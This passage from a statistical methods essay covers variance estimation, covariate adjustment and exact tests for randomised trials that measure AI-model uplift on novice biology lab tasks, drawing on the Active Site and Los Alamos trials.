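When the two arms are the same size, a correction that uses no covariates can lower Neyman's variance estimate by at most half. The reduction reaches half only if nobody succeeds without the model or everybody succeeds with it.

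When the uplift is small, almost no variance can be removed unless the unaided success rate is also close to zero. If about half of people succeed unaided, the share removed is roughly equal to the uplift, so an uplift of 2 points reduces the variance by about 2% and the standard error by about 1%. This limits the correction's value for release decisions. A developer trying to rule out a large uplift hopes for an estimate near zero, and the correction hardly lowers the upper end of the interval around such an estimate. It narrows the interval more when a trial finds a large effect, but the main conclusion is then less likely to depend on the correction.

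The correction can also leave a large excess in place when the average effect is small. In one of Ding and Dasgupta's simulated populations, the treatment helps 50 of 200 people and harms another 50. The average effect is zero, so the correction subtracts nothing, yet with arms of equal size Neyman's estimator averages twice the true variance.

### Scores

Many trials record a score, such as the number of hours a task took or the number of steps a person completed. Aronow and colleagues' method works for any such outcome. It starts from the form of the variance that contains S₁₀, the covariance between people's outcomes with and without the model. A larger covariance means a smaller effect variance and a larger variance of the estimate. To be safe, researchers therefore need the largest covariance that the scores in the two arms allow. They find it as follows:

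1. Sort the scores in each arm from lowest to highest.
2. Pair the scores by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. If the arms differ in size, match them by percentile, so that one person's score may be shared between two partners.
3. Average the products of the paired scores and subtract the product of the two arms' means. The result is the largest possible covariance.
4. Put this covariance into the variance formula, along with the usual estimates of S₁² and S₀².

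Suppose that three people score 40, 50 and 90 with the model, and three others score 30, 40 and 50 without it. Pairing the scores by rank gives differences of 10, 10 and 40. Their average is 20, as it would be under any pairing, but they are unequal, so if these six scores were typical of a large trial, the model could not have the same effect on everyone. Pairing in reverse order gives differences of −10, 10 and 60, which vary much more.

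Pairing scores in rank order gives the largest covariance. For example, pairing 90 with 50 and 40 with 30 gives products that sum to 5,700, while swapping the partners gives 4,700. Whenever a higher score has the lower partner, swapping partners raises the sum or leaves it unchanged, so no other arrangement can have a larger sum than rank order.

The method pairs outcomes by rank because every other pairing would give a variance that is the same or smaller. It does not assume that the model preserves people's ranking. On a pass-or-fail task with a positive uplift, pairing by rank matches every success without the model to a success with it. Under this pairing the model harms nobody, so the method gives the same bound as Ding and Dasgupta's theorem.

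Aronow and colleagues applied their method to a fundraising experiment for a gay rights organisation. Callers telephoned 1,561 people, and for 781 of them the script included a sentence revealing the caller's sexual orientation. Those 781 people gave $0.72 on average, compared with $1.40 in the other group, a difference of −$0.68. Neyman's estimator gives a variance of 0.199. His slightly tighter bound, which still assumes a correlation of 1 between the two sets of outcomes but lets one set vary more than the other, gives 0.196. The sharp bound is 0.186, 7% below Neyman's estimator. It narrows the 95% interval from (−$1.56, $0.19) to (−$1.53, $0.17), and both intervals include zero. With Neyman's estimator, the researchers would have needed more than 100 extra people to report a variance as low as 0.186.

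*Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (Mikhaeil and Green, 2024) is mainly about using such bounds after a regression, but it also reanalyses three more experiments. Without regression, the sharp bound lowered the variance by 2.4% in a study of whether a sitcom reduces prejudice, by 3.7% in a trial of treatments for lung injury, and by 14.6% in a study of how an expensive or a cheap example changes what people would pay for a hotel room.

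For scores, the gain depends on whether the two arms' distributions differ in shape. If a model raises every score by 20 points, the rank-paired differences are all equal, so there is no excess variance to remove even though the average uplift is large. Aronow and colleagues calculated the gain for several pairs of distributions, with arms of equal size. The bound is only 2% below Neyman's estimator when one arm's scores are spread evenly over the scale and the other's cluster towards the middle. It is 39% below when one arm's scores cluster at both ends of the scale and the other's cluster at one end.

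Mikhaeil and Green recommend a quick check using a Q-Q plot, which graphs the sorted outcomes of one arm against those of the other. If the points lie along the diagonal or a line parallel to it, the sharp bound will hardly differ from Neyman's estimator. They expect little gain in the many experiments where effects are small and similar from person to person.

### The risk in small samples

The theorem uses the true uplift, which researchers have to estimate. If the model changes nobody's result, there is no excess variance to subtract. But the estimated uplift will rarely be exactly zero, and because the formula depends only on its size, a chance difference between the arms in either direction lowers the corrected variance. Ding and Dasgupta warn that the correction can therefore understate the variance in small samples.

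They tested this by simulating trials with 30 people, 15 in each arm, in which the treatment changed nobody's result. In four of their five populations, the corrected intervals were 5% to 9% shorter than Neyman's and contained the true effect equally often, in about 94% to 96% of assignments. In the fifth population, where 15 people would succeed either way and 15 would fail either way, the corrected intervals contained the true effect in 85.8% of assignments, compared with 97.1% for Neyman's.

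Almost all of that fall comes from one kind of result. In about 12% of assignments in such a trial, one arm has ten successes and the other five, a difference of 33 points. Neyman's interval extends 35 points to either side of the estimate and includes zero, while the corrected interval extends 30 points and excludes it. In the other four populations, no possible result falls between the two limits. Ding and Dasgupta advise against the correction when the sample is small and both success rates are near 50%, and recommend it otherwise. The size of the fall depends on which results are possible in a particular trial, so a simulation with the planned numbers is a better guide than this rule.

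The risk is smaller in larger trials but doesn't disappear. Suppose the models in the Active Site trial had changed nobody's cell culture result, so that the same 95 of the 153 people would have succeeded under any assignment. Neyman's interval would contain zero in about 95% of all possible divisions into arms of 77 and 76, and the corrected interval would contain it in about 93%.

Aronow and colleagues found a similar loss of coverage when they simulated 25 million assignments of their fundraising experiment. When they assumed no effect on anyone, coverage was 95.2% with Neyman's estimator and 93.7% with the sharp bound. Most people gave nothing and a few gave a lot, which makes the variance hard to estimate even with 1,561 people. They then assumed that ten people who had given nothing after the standard call would have given $100 after the other one. Neyman's intervals then covered the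 true effect 96.7% of the time, while the narrower sharp intervals covered it 95.4% of the time, closer to the intended 95%.

Ding and Dasgupta's larger simulations, with 200 people, gave similar results. In 12 populations where success with the treatment was unrelated or positively related to success without it, the corrected intervals were narrower than Neyman's and kept their coverage. In seven other populations, where people who succeeded under one condition tended to fail under the other, even the corrected intervals were too wide.

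## What does covariate adjustment add?

Covariate adjustment changes the estimated uplift, whereas sharp bounds only shorten the interval around it. If the people assigned to the model arm were more skilled to begin with, adjustment subtracts the lead they would have had without the model. The estimate then varies less from one random assignment to another, which reduces its error.

### Correcting for a lucky draw

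Suppose 150 people take a skills test, and their scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. Researchers then randomly assign 75 of them to a model arm and 75 to a control arm, and everyone does a graded task. In each arm, task scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.6 with test scores. Someone who scores one point higher on the test therefore tends to score 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.3 points higher on the task.

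In about one trial in eight, chance alone will make the arms' average test scores differ by a point or more. Suppose the model arm starts one point ahead on the test and finishes 0.9 points ahead on the task. If the model did nothing, we would expect a lead of 0.3 points on the task, so the adjusted estimate of the uplift is 0.6 points.

Lin (2013), in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data*, compares covariate adjustment with a problem from botany. A researcher in the 1930s wanted to estimate the average surface area of the leaves on a plant. Weighing a leaf is faster than measuring its area, so he weighed every leaf and measured the area of a few. If the measured leaves were lighter than average, he could raise his estimate accordingly. Similarly, researchers in an uplift trial see the outcome with the model for only half the participants, but they have a test score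 for all of them.

Without adjustment, the variance of the estimated uplift in the invented trial is 4/75 + 4/75 = 0.107, and the standard error is 0.33. The test accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the variance in task scores. Adjusting for the test removes that share, which leaves a variance of 0.068 and a standard error of 0.26, so the 95% margin of error falls from 0.64 to 0.51 points. Without the test, researchers would need about 150/(1 − 0.36) = 234 people to get the same margin of error.

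The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a weak predictor achieves very little:

| Correlation between test and task | Variance removed | Standard error | People needed for the same precision without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.31 | 165 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.28 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.26 | 234 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.20 | 417 |

### Freedman's objections

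The traditional adjustment fits one regression to all participants, predicting each person's outcome from their arm and test score, with a single slope for the test score. Textbooks justify it by assuming that outcomes follow a straight line plus random error and that the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome. Freedman (2008), in *On Regression Adjustments in Experiments with Several Treatments*, asked how the method performs under Neyman's assumptions, where outcomes are fixed, effects can differ from person to person and only the assignment is random. He objected that the adjusted estimate can be biased, that it can be less precise than the plain difference in means, and that its usual standard error can be wrong.

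The bias arises because researchers estimate the slope from the same random assignment they use it to correct. Freedman gives an example with six participants, of whom one gets treatment A, one gets B and four get C. Everyone would score 2 points more with C than with A. His published averages cover 15 assignments, but there are 30, because swapping the people who get A and B makes a new assignment. Over all 30, the regression estimate of C's advantage over A averages 0.72 points instead of 2. The plain difference in means has no such bias. Six people is an extreme case, and the bias shrinks faster than the standard error as a trial grows. Making a trial four times as large cuts the bias to roughly a quarter and the standard error to half.

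An example from Lin shows how adjustment can reduce precision. Suppose nine-tenths of participants get the model, and each extra point on the baseline test predicts an outcome 10 points higher with the model but only 2 points higher without it. By chance, the model arm's average test score is one point below the average for all participants. The control arm is a ninth of the size, so its average must be nine points above. Correcting each arm with its own slope adds 10 to the model arm's mean outcome and subtracts 9 × 2 = 18 from the control arm's, which raises the estimated uplift by 28. But a regression that fits one slope to both arms gets a slope of about 9.2, because most participants are in the model arm. It adds 9.2 to the model arm's mean and subtracts 82.8 from the control arm's, which raises the estimate by 92. The chance imbalance made the unadjusted estimate 28 points too low,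 and the adjustment makes it about 64 points too high.

The same regression does no harm when the arms are the same size. Its single slope is then about 6, midway between the model arm's slope of 10 and the control arm's slope of 2. If the model arm's average test score is one point below the overall average, the control arm's is one point above it, and the total correction is 6 + 6 = 12. Separate slopes would give the same total, 10 + 2 = 12.

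The standard error that regression software reports by default can be too large or too small, whatever the trial's size. In another of Freedman's examples, half of the participants get treatment B, a quarter get A and a quarter get C, and the researchers compare A with C. The reported standard error is 15% too large if outcomes under B vary as much as those under A and C, and 9% too small if their variance is a quarter as large. The usual formula pools the variation of all three groups, even though the comparison doesn't involve B.

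Freedman would allow regression adjustment, but he recommended that researchers report the unadjusted comparison between the arms first and explain any difference between it and the adjusted result.

### A separate slope for each arm

Lin replied that in large enough trials these problems are minor or easy to fix. His remedy for the loss of precision is to fit a separate slope in each arm:

1. In the model arm, fit a line that predicts outcomes from test scores, and read off the prediction at the average test score of all participants.
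2. Do the same in the control arm.
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first.

If Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the arms' mean outcomes, x̄₁ and x̄₀ their mean test scores, x̄ the mean test score of all participants, and b₁ and b₀ the two slopes, the estimate is

τ̂ = [Ȳ₁ + b₁(x̄ − x̄₁)] − [Ȳ₀ + b₀(x̄ − x̄₀)]

You can get the same number from a single regression on the arm, the test score minus its overall mean, and the product of the two. It is called an interacted regression because the product is an interaction term. The coefficient on the arm is the adjusted uplift. Subtracting the mean is essential because otherwise this coefficient would be the estimated effect on someone who scored zero on the test.

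Lin tested the method under deliberately difficult conditions. In his simulated population of 1,000 people, the covariate was related much more closely to the effect of the treatment than to the outcomes, and the relationships were curved. He drew 40,000 random assignments for each of several splits between the arms. With 750 people in one arm, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.093 without adjustment, 0.171 with a single slope and 0.081 with separate slopes. With 500 in each arm, it was 0.053 without adjustment and 0.047 with either regression. With 600 in the treated arm, separate slopes made almost no difference (0.050 against 0.049).

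The method also works for pass-or-fail tasks coded as 1 and 0. The fitted line may predict a success rate above 100% for some people, but this doesn't matter because only the arms' averages enter the estimate. Many researchers prefer logistic regression because it keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. Freedman warned that randomisation doesn't justify the logistic model any better than the linear one, and that the usual logistic estimate of the odds ratio may be severely biased. His preliminary calculations favoured the linear regression.

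### Why a large trial cannot lose precision

Neyman's derivation shows why it is safe to fit a separate slope in each arm. The variance of the estimate is proportional to the variance, across participants, of aᵢ = Yᵢ(1)/N₁ + Yᵢ(0)/N₀.

Imagine that the researchers fix both slopes before the assignment. Adjustment then amounts to replacing each person's two outcomes with Yᵢ(1) − b₁(xᵢ − x̄) and Yᵢ(0) − b₀(xᵢ − x̄), and taking the plain difference in means. The amounts subtracted average zero over all participants, so τ stays the same and the estimate is exactly unbiased. Each person's swing becomes

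aᵢ − c(xᵢ − x̄), where c = b₁/N₁ + b₀/N₀

The best value of c is the one that makes these new swings vary least. By definition, that is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts the original swings from test scores. Because a swing is a weighted sum of the two potential outcomes, its slope is the same weighted sum of their slopes:

best c = β₁/N₁ + β₀/N₀

Here β₁ and β₀ are the slopes that researchers would find if they could see everyone's outcome both with and without the model. Separate regressions in the two arms estimate these slopes. Leaving the data unadjusted means setting c to zero, which is as good as the best value only when test scores are uncorrelated with the swings. The argument doesn't require a linear relationship between test scores and outcomes.

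By the same algebra, using a single slope in a large trial gives c = β₁/N₀ + β₀/N₁, which has the arm sizes the wrong way round. This is harmless if the arms are equal in size or the two slopes are the same.

In practice, researchers estimate the slopes from the trial. For the model arm, this adds an error of (b₁ − β₁)(x̄ − x̄₁), the error in the slope times the chance imbalance in test scores. Both factors roughly halve when a trial becomes four times as large, so their product falls to a quarter while the standard error only halves. These products also cause the small-sample bias. The guarantee therefore holds for large trials but weakens when researchers adjust for many covariates in a small trial.

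A trial of about 150 people seems large enough to adjust for a single covariate. Lin reanalysed an experiment at a Canadian university in which 157 male students were offered support services and 58 of them were also offered money for good grades. He simulated 250,000 random assignments, assuming that the money had no effect. Adjusting for high-school grades lowered the standard deviation of the estimated effect from 0.158 to 0.147 on the four-point grade scale, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.4% to 95.1% of the time. He estimated the bias in the real data at about 0.0002 grade points, compared with a standard error of 0.146.

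### Why the robust variance stays conservative

Call the part of each potential outcome that the test can't predict its residual, eᵢ(1) with the model and eᵢ(0) without it:

eᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(1) − Ȳ(1) − β₁(xᵢ − x̄)

Ȳ(1) is the mean outcome that all participants would have with the model, and eᵢ(0) has the same form. In a large trial, the variance of the interacted estimate is Neyman's formula with residuals in place of outcomes:

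Variance ≈ S²(e₁)/N₁ + S²(e₀)/N₀ − S²(e₁ − e₀)/N

The last term again requires both results for the same person. Robust standard errors in effect estimate the first two terms and leave out the last, so in large trials the robust variance, like Neyman's, is either right or too big. Lin proved this both for regressions with one slope shared by the two groups and for regressions with a separate slope for each group.

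With a single slope, the excess is the whole effect variance divided by N, as it is for the plain difference in means. With separate slopes, it is only the part of the effect variance that the test can't predict, divided by N. This is a reason to prefer separate slopes even when the arms are the same size and both regressions have the same true precision. Suppose each additional test point in the invented trial predicted 0.4 more points on the task with the model and 0.2 more without it. The true variance would be the same for both regressions, but the estimated variance would be about 6% smaller with separate slopes.

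In small trials, the basic robust formula tends to give standard errors that are too small. HC2 partly corrects this, and a version called HC3 corrects it more strongly.

### Sharp bounds after adjustment

Aronow and colleagues' bound can also reduce the overestimate of variance that remains after adjustment. It originally applied only to the plain difference in means, but Mikhaeil and Green extended it to adjusted estimates. The extended method pairs the two arms' residuals, rather than their outcomes, by rank. The resulting variance estimate is never larger than the conventional one.

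The extension needs a proof because the residuals depend on the estimated lines and would change if the assignment changed. Mikhaeil and Green show that this extra variation becomes negligible in large trials, provided that the predictions stabilise as the trial grows. Their result covers straight lines and any other prediction method that meets this condition. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) likewise treats Lin's regression as a special case of a wider family of adjustments.

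Mikhaeil and Green tested the bound on a simulated population in which a treatment does nothing for some people and moves everyone else to a score of around 10, far above their untreated score. They varied the share of people affected. When the treatment affects nobody or everybody, the sharp bound is no better than Neyman's own tighter bound, which assumes a correlation of 1. For shares in between, effects differ greatly from person to person and the sharp bound is clearly lower. In a second simulation, where the treatment affected nobody, all the variance estimators were biased in small samples. The sharp estimator's bias was about as large as the robust estimator's and faded quickly. These comparisons are of average variance estimates, so they don't show how often intervals contain the truth in a small trial, where the unadjusted bound sometimes fell short.

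Covariate adjustment can make the sharp bound more or less useful. The table gives the estimated variances for the three experiments that Mikhaeil and Green reanalysed, each in the units of its own outcome.

| Experiment | No covariates | Adjusted | Adjusted, with the sharp bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom and prejudice | 9.29 | 2.38 | 2.02 |
| Hotel prices | 176.5 | 122.3 | 107.5 |
| Lung injury | 0.00929 | 0.00865 | 0.00850 |

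In the sitcom study, adjustment removed 74% of the variance, and the sharp bound removed 15% of the remainder. Without adjustment, the bound removed only 2.4%. The spread in people's attitudes had hidden a difference in shape between the two groups' distributions, which appeared once the regression removed most of that spread. In the lung injury trial, however, adjustment lowered the bound's contribution from 3.7% to 1.7%. In all three experiments, adjustment reduced the variance more than the bound did. When covariates predict the outcome almost completely, little variance remains for the bound to remove.

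The sitcom study had an unusually good covariate. Participants rated their warmth towards Arab people from 0 to 100 before and after watching, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.83 in the comparison group. Lin cites Schochet's review of eight social experiments, in which covariates explained more than 30% of the variance only when they included an earlier measurement of the outcome and the outcome was a standardised test score or medical costs. The invented uplift trial's figure of 36% is therefore optimistic unless its skills test closely resembles the task.

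### What predicted success in the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial provides an example of the covariates available to uplift trials. Hong and colleagues checked whether several traits predicted success at cell culture, the one core task that many participants completed. They report odds ratios, the factor by which the odds of success change when a trait is one standard deviation higher. A ratio of 1 means no relationship.

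Neither prior biology experience (odds ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.72 to 1.43) nor self-reported experience with language models (odds ratio 1.05) clearly predicted the outcome. For biology experience, this is probably in part because the trial admitted only novices. Their average experience score was about 5 out of 30, so they differed little in biology experience.

Experience may have helped people who worked without a model and slightly hindered those who had one. The odds ratio for biology experience was 1.21 in the internet arm and 0.82 in the model arm. For experience with language models, it was 1.35 and 0.78. All four intervals include 1, so these differences may be noise. Even if they are real, adjustment would add almost no precision, because with arms of equal size the best correction depends on the sum of the two slopes, and here they nearly cancel.

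Non-verbal reasoning predicted success, with an odds ratio of 1.91 per standard deviation (interval 1.24 to 2.94) that was similar in both arms. In a group where 62% succeed, someone one standard deviation above average would have about a 76% chance of success. But only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the study.

### Why the timing of a covariate matters

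Adjustment is safe only for covariates that the assignment cannot have affected. Suppose the skills test in the invented trial came at the end, and eight weeks with the model had raised people's scores by 2 points. The regression would treat those 2 points as a difference that existed before the trial and subtract 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points from the estimated uplift. This would remove part of the effect the trial was meant to measure, and a larger trial would not correct the error.

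Early results from the trial itself are equally unsuitable for adjustment. All participants in the Active Site trial began with a pipetting task, and those who succeeded needed a median of five attempts in the model arm and eight in the internet arm. The models may have helped with pipetting, so adjusting for the number of attempts as a measure of manual skill could hide some of their benefit.

Eight weeks of laboratory work with a model seem unlikely to change anyone's score on a puzzle test, and the average scores were close (114.4 in the model arm and 115.5 in the internet arm). But effort and fatigue also affect such scores, and they could differ between arms. Missing scores are a bigger problem, because restricting the analysis to the 127 people who took the test would compare only those who stayed to the end, and the model may have influenced who stayed.

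Even the survey of prior experience may have come too late. Hong and colleagues' diagram of the trial shows the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants had spent several days in their arm, knowing which it was. Those days could have changed how they rated their prior experience.

Adjusting for the reasoning test would have removed roughly 9% of the variance for cell culture if everyone had taken the test before assignment. For a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, a covariate explains a share of the variance equal to about p(1 − p) times the square of the log odds ratio. Here that is 0.236 × 0.42, or 10%, which falls to about 8% after allowing for success rates levelling off near 0 and 100%. The interval for the odds ratio is compatible with a share anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

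A 9% reduction in variance would lower the standard error from 7.8 to about 7.5 percentage points, equivalent to recruiting about 15 more people. The sharp bound removed 13% of the variance for the same task without using covariates. For the core sequence, which only nine people completed, p(1 − p) is so small that a covariate with the same odds ratio would remove about 2% of the variance.

### What to measure before the assignment

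Trials could collect better covariates before randomisation. All participants in the Active Site trial took a four-hour course on using language models before they were randomised. A graded exercise at the end would have measured their skill with the models, and they could have taken a reasoning test the same day. A written biology test might also separate novices better than self-rated experience does, though the trial provides no evidence on that.

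The closest equivalent of the sitcom study's first rating would be a short practical exercise that everyone does without a model. It would probably predict success better than any questionnaire, but it would also teach people something. In a trial of complete novices, half a day of practice could raise the success rate in both arms and change the quantity the trial estimates, which a reasoning test would not do.

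Each participant's preference for the morning or afternoon session was certainly available as a covariate before assignment. An interacted regression with a session variable gives the same estimate as computing the uplift in each session and averaging the two, weighted by the number of participants in each. It therefore also accounts for the organisers' randomisation within sessions.

Researchers should choose their covariates before they see any outcomes. Ten candidates give over a thousand possible sets, and someone who tries them all can pick the answer they like. Lin considers this danger and the need for transparency the strongest reasons to support Freedman's preference for unadjusted results. He calls the plain difference in means the "hands above the table" estimate, because nobody can have obtained it by searching through regressions. A developer reporting on its own model can publish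 the unadjusted estimate beside a planned adjusted one with almost no extra work, and doing so removes an obvious reason for suspicion.

### Predictions from people outside the trial

The small-sample bias comes from estimating slopes within the trial, so researchers can avoid it by taking the slopes from a pilot study or an earlier trial of the same task. As Lin notes, an adjustment that doesn't depend on the random assignment leaves the estimate exactly unbiased, whatever the size of the trial. Researchers repeating the Active Site trial, for example, could give the reasoning test first and use the slope from the original 127 people, roughly 14 percentage points of cell culture success per standard deviation of test score.

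A borrowed slope can improve precision even if it is inaccurate. In the invented trial the best slope is 0.3, and any value between 0 and 0.6 gives a more precise estimate than no adjustment. A slope of 0.45, which is 50% too high, still lowers the standard error from 0.33 to 0.28. A slope above 0.6 makes the estimate less precise than no adjustment. The borrowed slope could be that high if the earlier participants ranged from beginners to experienced biologists and their test scores predicted success much more strongly than novices' scores do.

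Researchers can also use records from earlier participants to build a formula that combines reasoning, education and test results into one predicted score, then apply it to each new recruit before assignment. Entering that score as the only covariate in an interacted regression rescales it using the trial's own data. If the formula is useless, the fitted slopes will be close to zero and a large trial will lose no precision. The regression also estimates only one slope per arm, however many facts went into the score, which matters when an arm has 75 people.

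## Does the method hold when the trial is small or successes are rare?

Two of Neyman's results hold for a trial of any size. Over all possible assignments, the difference in means averages exactly τ, and his variance estimator averages at least the true variance. The 95% interval has no such guarantee, because it relies on the estimates following a bell curve and on the estimated variance being close to its average. Both require enough people, with enough successes and failures among them. Covariate adjustment also needs a fairly large trial to improve precision reliably.

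### Five people in each arm

If all five people in the model arm succeed and all five in the other arm fail, Neyman's estimated variance is zero, as it was for two of the assignments in the four-person trial. His interval then has no width and contains only an uplift of 100 points, which is more certainty than results from ten people can justify.

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a different approach in 1935, the randomisation test. It assumes that the model changed nobody's result. The five people who succeeded would then have succeeded in either arm, and only chance put them all in the model arm. There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten, and only one of them gives those five. The P-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the model, is therefore 1/252, or 0.004. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this calculation is called Fisher's exact test. This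 version is one-sided. A two-sided test also counts the result in which all five successes fall in the other arm, which doubles the P-value to 0.008.

The test does not rely on a bell curve or an estimated variance, but it tests only the narrow hypothesis that the model changed nobody's result, called the strong null hypothesis. The weak null hypothesis is that the average uplift is zero, which can be true even if the model helps some people and harms as many others. Rejecting the strong null shows that the model changed somebody's result, but not how large the average uplift is.

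An exact interval gives a range for the average uplift. Li and Ding (2015), in *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome*, describe a method that builds one out of many randomisation tests:

1. List every possible make-up of the group that fits the results. A make-up is the number of people who would succeed either way, only with the model, only without it, or not at all.
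2. For each make-up, work out how often the estimate would miss the true uplift by at least as much as the observed estimate does.
3. Discard the make-ups for which this happens in less than 5% of assignments. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest uplift among the rest.

In the ten-person example, suppose three people succeed either way, two fail either way and five succeed only with the model. The true uplift is then 50 points. Of the 252 possible assignments, ten give an estimate of 100 points and ten give an estimate of 0, which is equally far from the true value. Together these are 7.9% of assignments, so the method does not reject this make-up. If the true uplift is 40 points, at most 12 of the 252 assignments (4.8%) give an estimate at least as far from the true value as 100 is, whatever the make-up, so the method rejects 40. The exact interval therefore runs from 50 to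 100 points. The method rejects a value of the average uplift only if it rejects every make-up that could produce it, so it applies to the weak null as well as the strong one.

An exact interval can be narrower than Neyman's. In one of Li and Ding's examples, 6 of 10 people succeed in one arm and 4 of 10 in the other. The exact interval runs from −20 to 50 percentage points, while Neyman's runs from −25 to 65. The exact method uses the true variance for each possible make-up of the group, so it already uses the information behind the sharp bound.

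The main obstacle has been computing time. Rigdon and Hudgens devised the approach in 2015, but the number of tests it required grew with the fourth power of the number of participants. Li and Ding reduced this to the square of that number, so a trial of 153 people needs about 23,000 tests instead of 550 million. *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (2026) reduces the growth to logarithmic for trials that assign each person by a fair coin toss or randomise within matched pairs.

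### The Los Alamos trial

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory with five people per arm. The ten participants were employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. One arm had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other had only the internet. Everyone attempted the same three-day task with safe materials, in which each day's work depended on success the day before. Participants worked separately and had two attempts. An expert gave brief guidance to anyone who got stuck, so the trial did not measure what people could do without expert help.

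The table shows the results, with one-sided P-values from Fisher's exact test calculated from the counts.

| Outcome | With the model | Internet only | Estimated uplift | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 0.50 |
| Product confirmed by laboratory analysis | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 points | 0.50 |

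(The article's text mentions one extra success in the internet arm on the second attempt, but its participant-by-participant results show two, which matches the total of three.)

For the first attempt, Neyman's standard error is 32 points and his interval runs from −22 to 102 points, above the largest possible uplift of 100. The exact interval runs from −20 to 70 points. The uplift can't exceed 70 points because two people failed with the model and one succeeded without it, which leaves at most seven of the ten for whom the model could have turned failure into success.

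Romero-Severson and colleagues did no significance tests. They describe their results as consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with the model having done harm. They also argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies in general, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record where people go wrong and how they use the model. For example, in early tests with a version that handled video and speech, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

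Ten people are enough to provide useful observations of this kind. Variation between participants is a weaker reason to give up on testing, because Neyman's and Fisher's methods both allow for any amount of it. The difficulty at Los Alamos was the size of the trial. With five people per arm, only three results give a one-sided P-value below 0.05: five successes against none, four against none, and five against one.

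The task was also too easy. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody completes without a model, and their own results support this. Because three of the five people in the internet arm finished within two attempts, even a perfect score in the model arm would have given a P-value of 0.22.

### Many participants, few successes

A large trial can have the same problem if hardly anyone succeeds. Suppose 153 people take part, 77 of them with a model, and four people would succeed in either arm while everyone else would fail in both. In 12% of assignments, all four end up in the same arm and Neyman's interval wrongly excludes zero, which should happen in about 5% of assignments. If all four are in the model arm, the estimated uplift is 5.2 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.2 to 10.2. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided P-value of 0.06 for the same result.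 The interval's error rate is zero with three such people, 6% with five and 3% with six. It varies this much because so few different results are possible.

Hong and colleagues ran into this problem after the Active Site trial had started, having planned for many more successes. Based on pilot simulations of the three core tasks, they assumed 18.8% of people would complete the sequence with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. They needed about 75 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting this difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Their registered plan specified a z-test, which divides the difference between the success rates by its standard error and compares the result with a bell curve.

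Only nine people completed the sequence, so Hong and colleagues judged the z-test inappropriate and switched to a one-sided Fisher's exact test. They registered the new analysis plan after the trial had begun but before the analysts knew who was in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen the test for the answer it gave. The choice didn't affect the main conclusion. The model arm had fewer successes than the internet arm, and Fisher's test gave a P-value of 0.759.

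The low success rates made real improvements hard to detect. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the internet arm's observed success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a success rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). But when successes are rare, success rates also vary less from one random assignment to another. Neyman's standard error would have been about 7.2 points at the planned success rates, but it was actually 3.8. The smaller standard error meant the trial could still rule out an uplift as large as the planned 21.6 points.

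### Three P-values for one result

Cell culture had plenty of successes, 53 of 77 against 42 of 76, yet different methods still give different answers. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided P-value of 0.059. Dividing the estimated uplift of 13.6 points by Neyman's standard error of 7.8 gives 1.73, which corresponds to a one-sided P-value of about 0.041. With Ding and Dasgupta's corrected standard error of 7.3 points, it falls to about 0.032. Someone who insists on a threshold of 0.05 would therefore call the result significant with two of the methods and not with the third. (The usual 95% interval includes zero because it matches a two-sided test, for which Neyman's P-value is 0.083.)

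Most of the gap between 0.059 and 0.041 arises because successes come in whole numbers. If the models changed nobody's result, the same 95 people would succeed under any assignment, and exactly 53 of them would be in the model arm in about 3% of assignments. Fisher's P-value includes all of that 3%, whereas a bell curve, being smooth, in effect includes only half. Subtracting the other half from 0.059 leaves about 0.044.

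Fisher's test is for the strong null and Neyman's is for the weak null, but the difference hardly affects the numbers here. Under the strong null, in which the models changed nobody's result, the true standard error would be 7.9 points, almost the same as Neyman's estimate.

The P-value fell from 0.041 to 0.032 for another reason. The correction depends on the estimated uplift of 13.6 points and would be zero if the average uplift were zero. The P-value of 0.032 therefore depends on a nonzero uplift, even though the hypothesis being tested is that the average uplift is zero.

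No method has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% here. If the models changed nobody's result, a one-sided test at the 5% level with either of the other standard errors would raise a false alarm in 5.9% of assignments. Fisher's test would do so in 2.9%, because it requires at least 54 of the 95 successes to fall in the model arm. A reader who wants a firm limit on false alarms has reason to prefer Fisher's test, while someone more worried about missing real uplift may accept the 5.9% rate.

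### Regression with few participants

Small trials cause extra trouble for regression because one unusual participant can determine the slope. Suppose the five people in an arm scored 4, 5, 5, 6 and 20 on a test before the trial. The person who scored 20 has a leverage of 0.99, where the maximum is 1, so the fitted line passes very close to their outcome, whatever it is. If their outcome is 10 points away from the line fitted to the other four people, their residual in the full regression is only 0.09 points.

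Robust standard errors use these residuals, so the basic formula assigns almost no error to the least certain part of the fit. It uses this person's squared residual of 0.008. HC2 divides that residual by 1 minus the leverage, which gives 0.9. HC3 divides it by the square of 1 minus the leverage, which gives 100, the squared distance from the line through the other four people. HC3 is therefore safer when a few people have unusual covariates.

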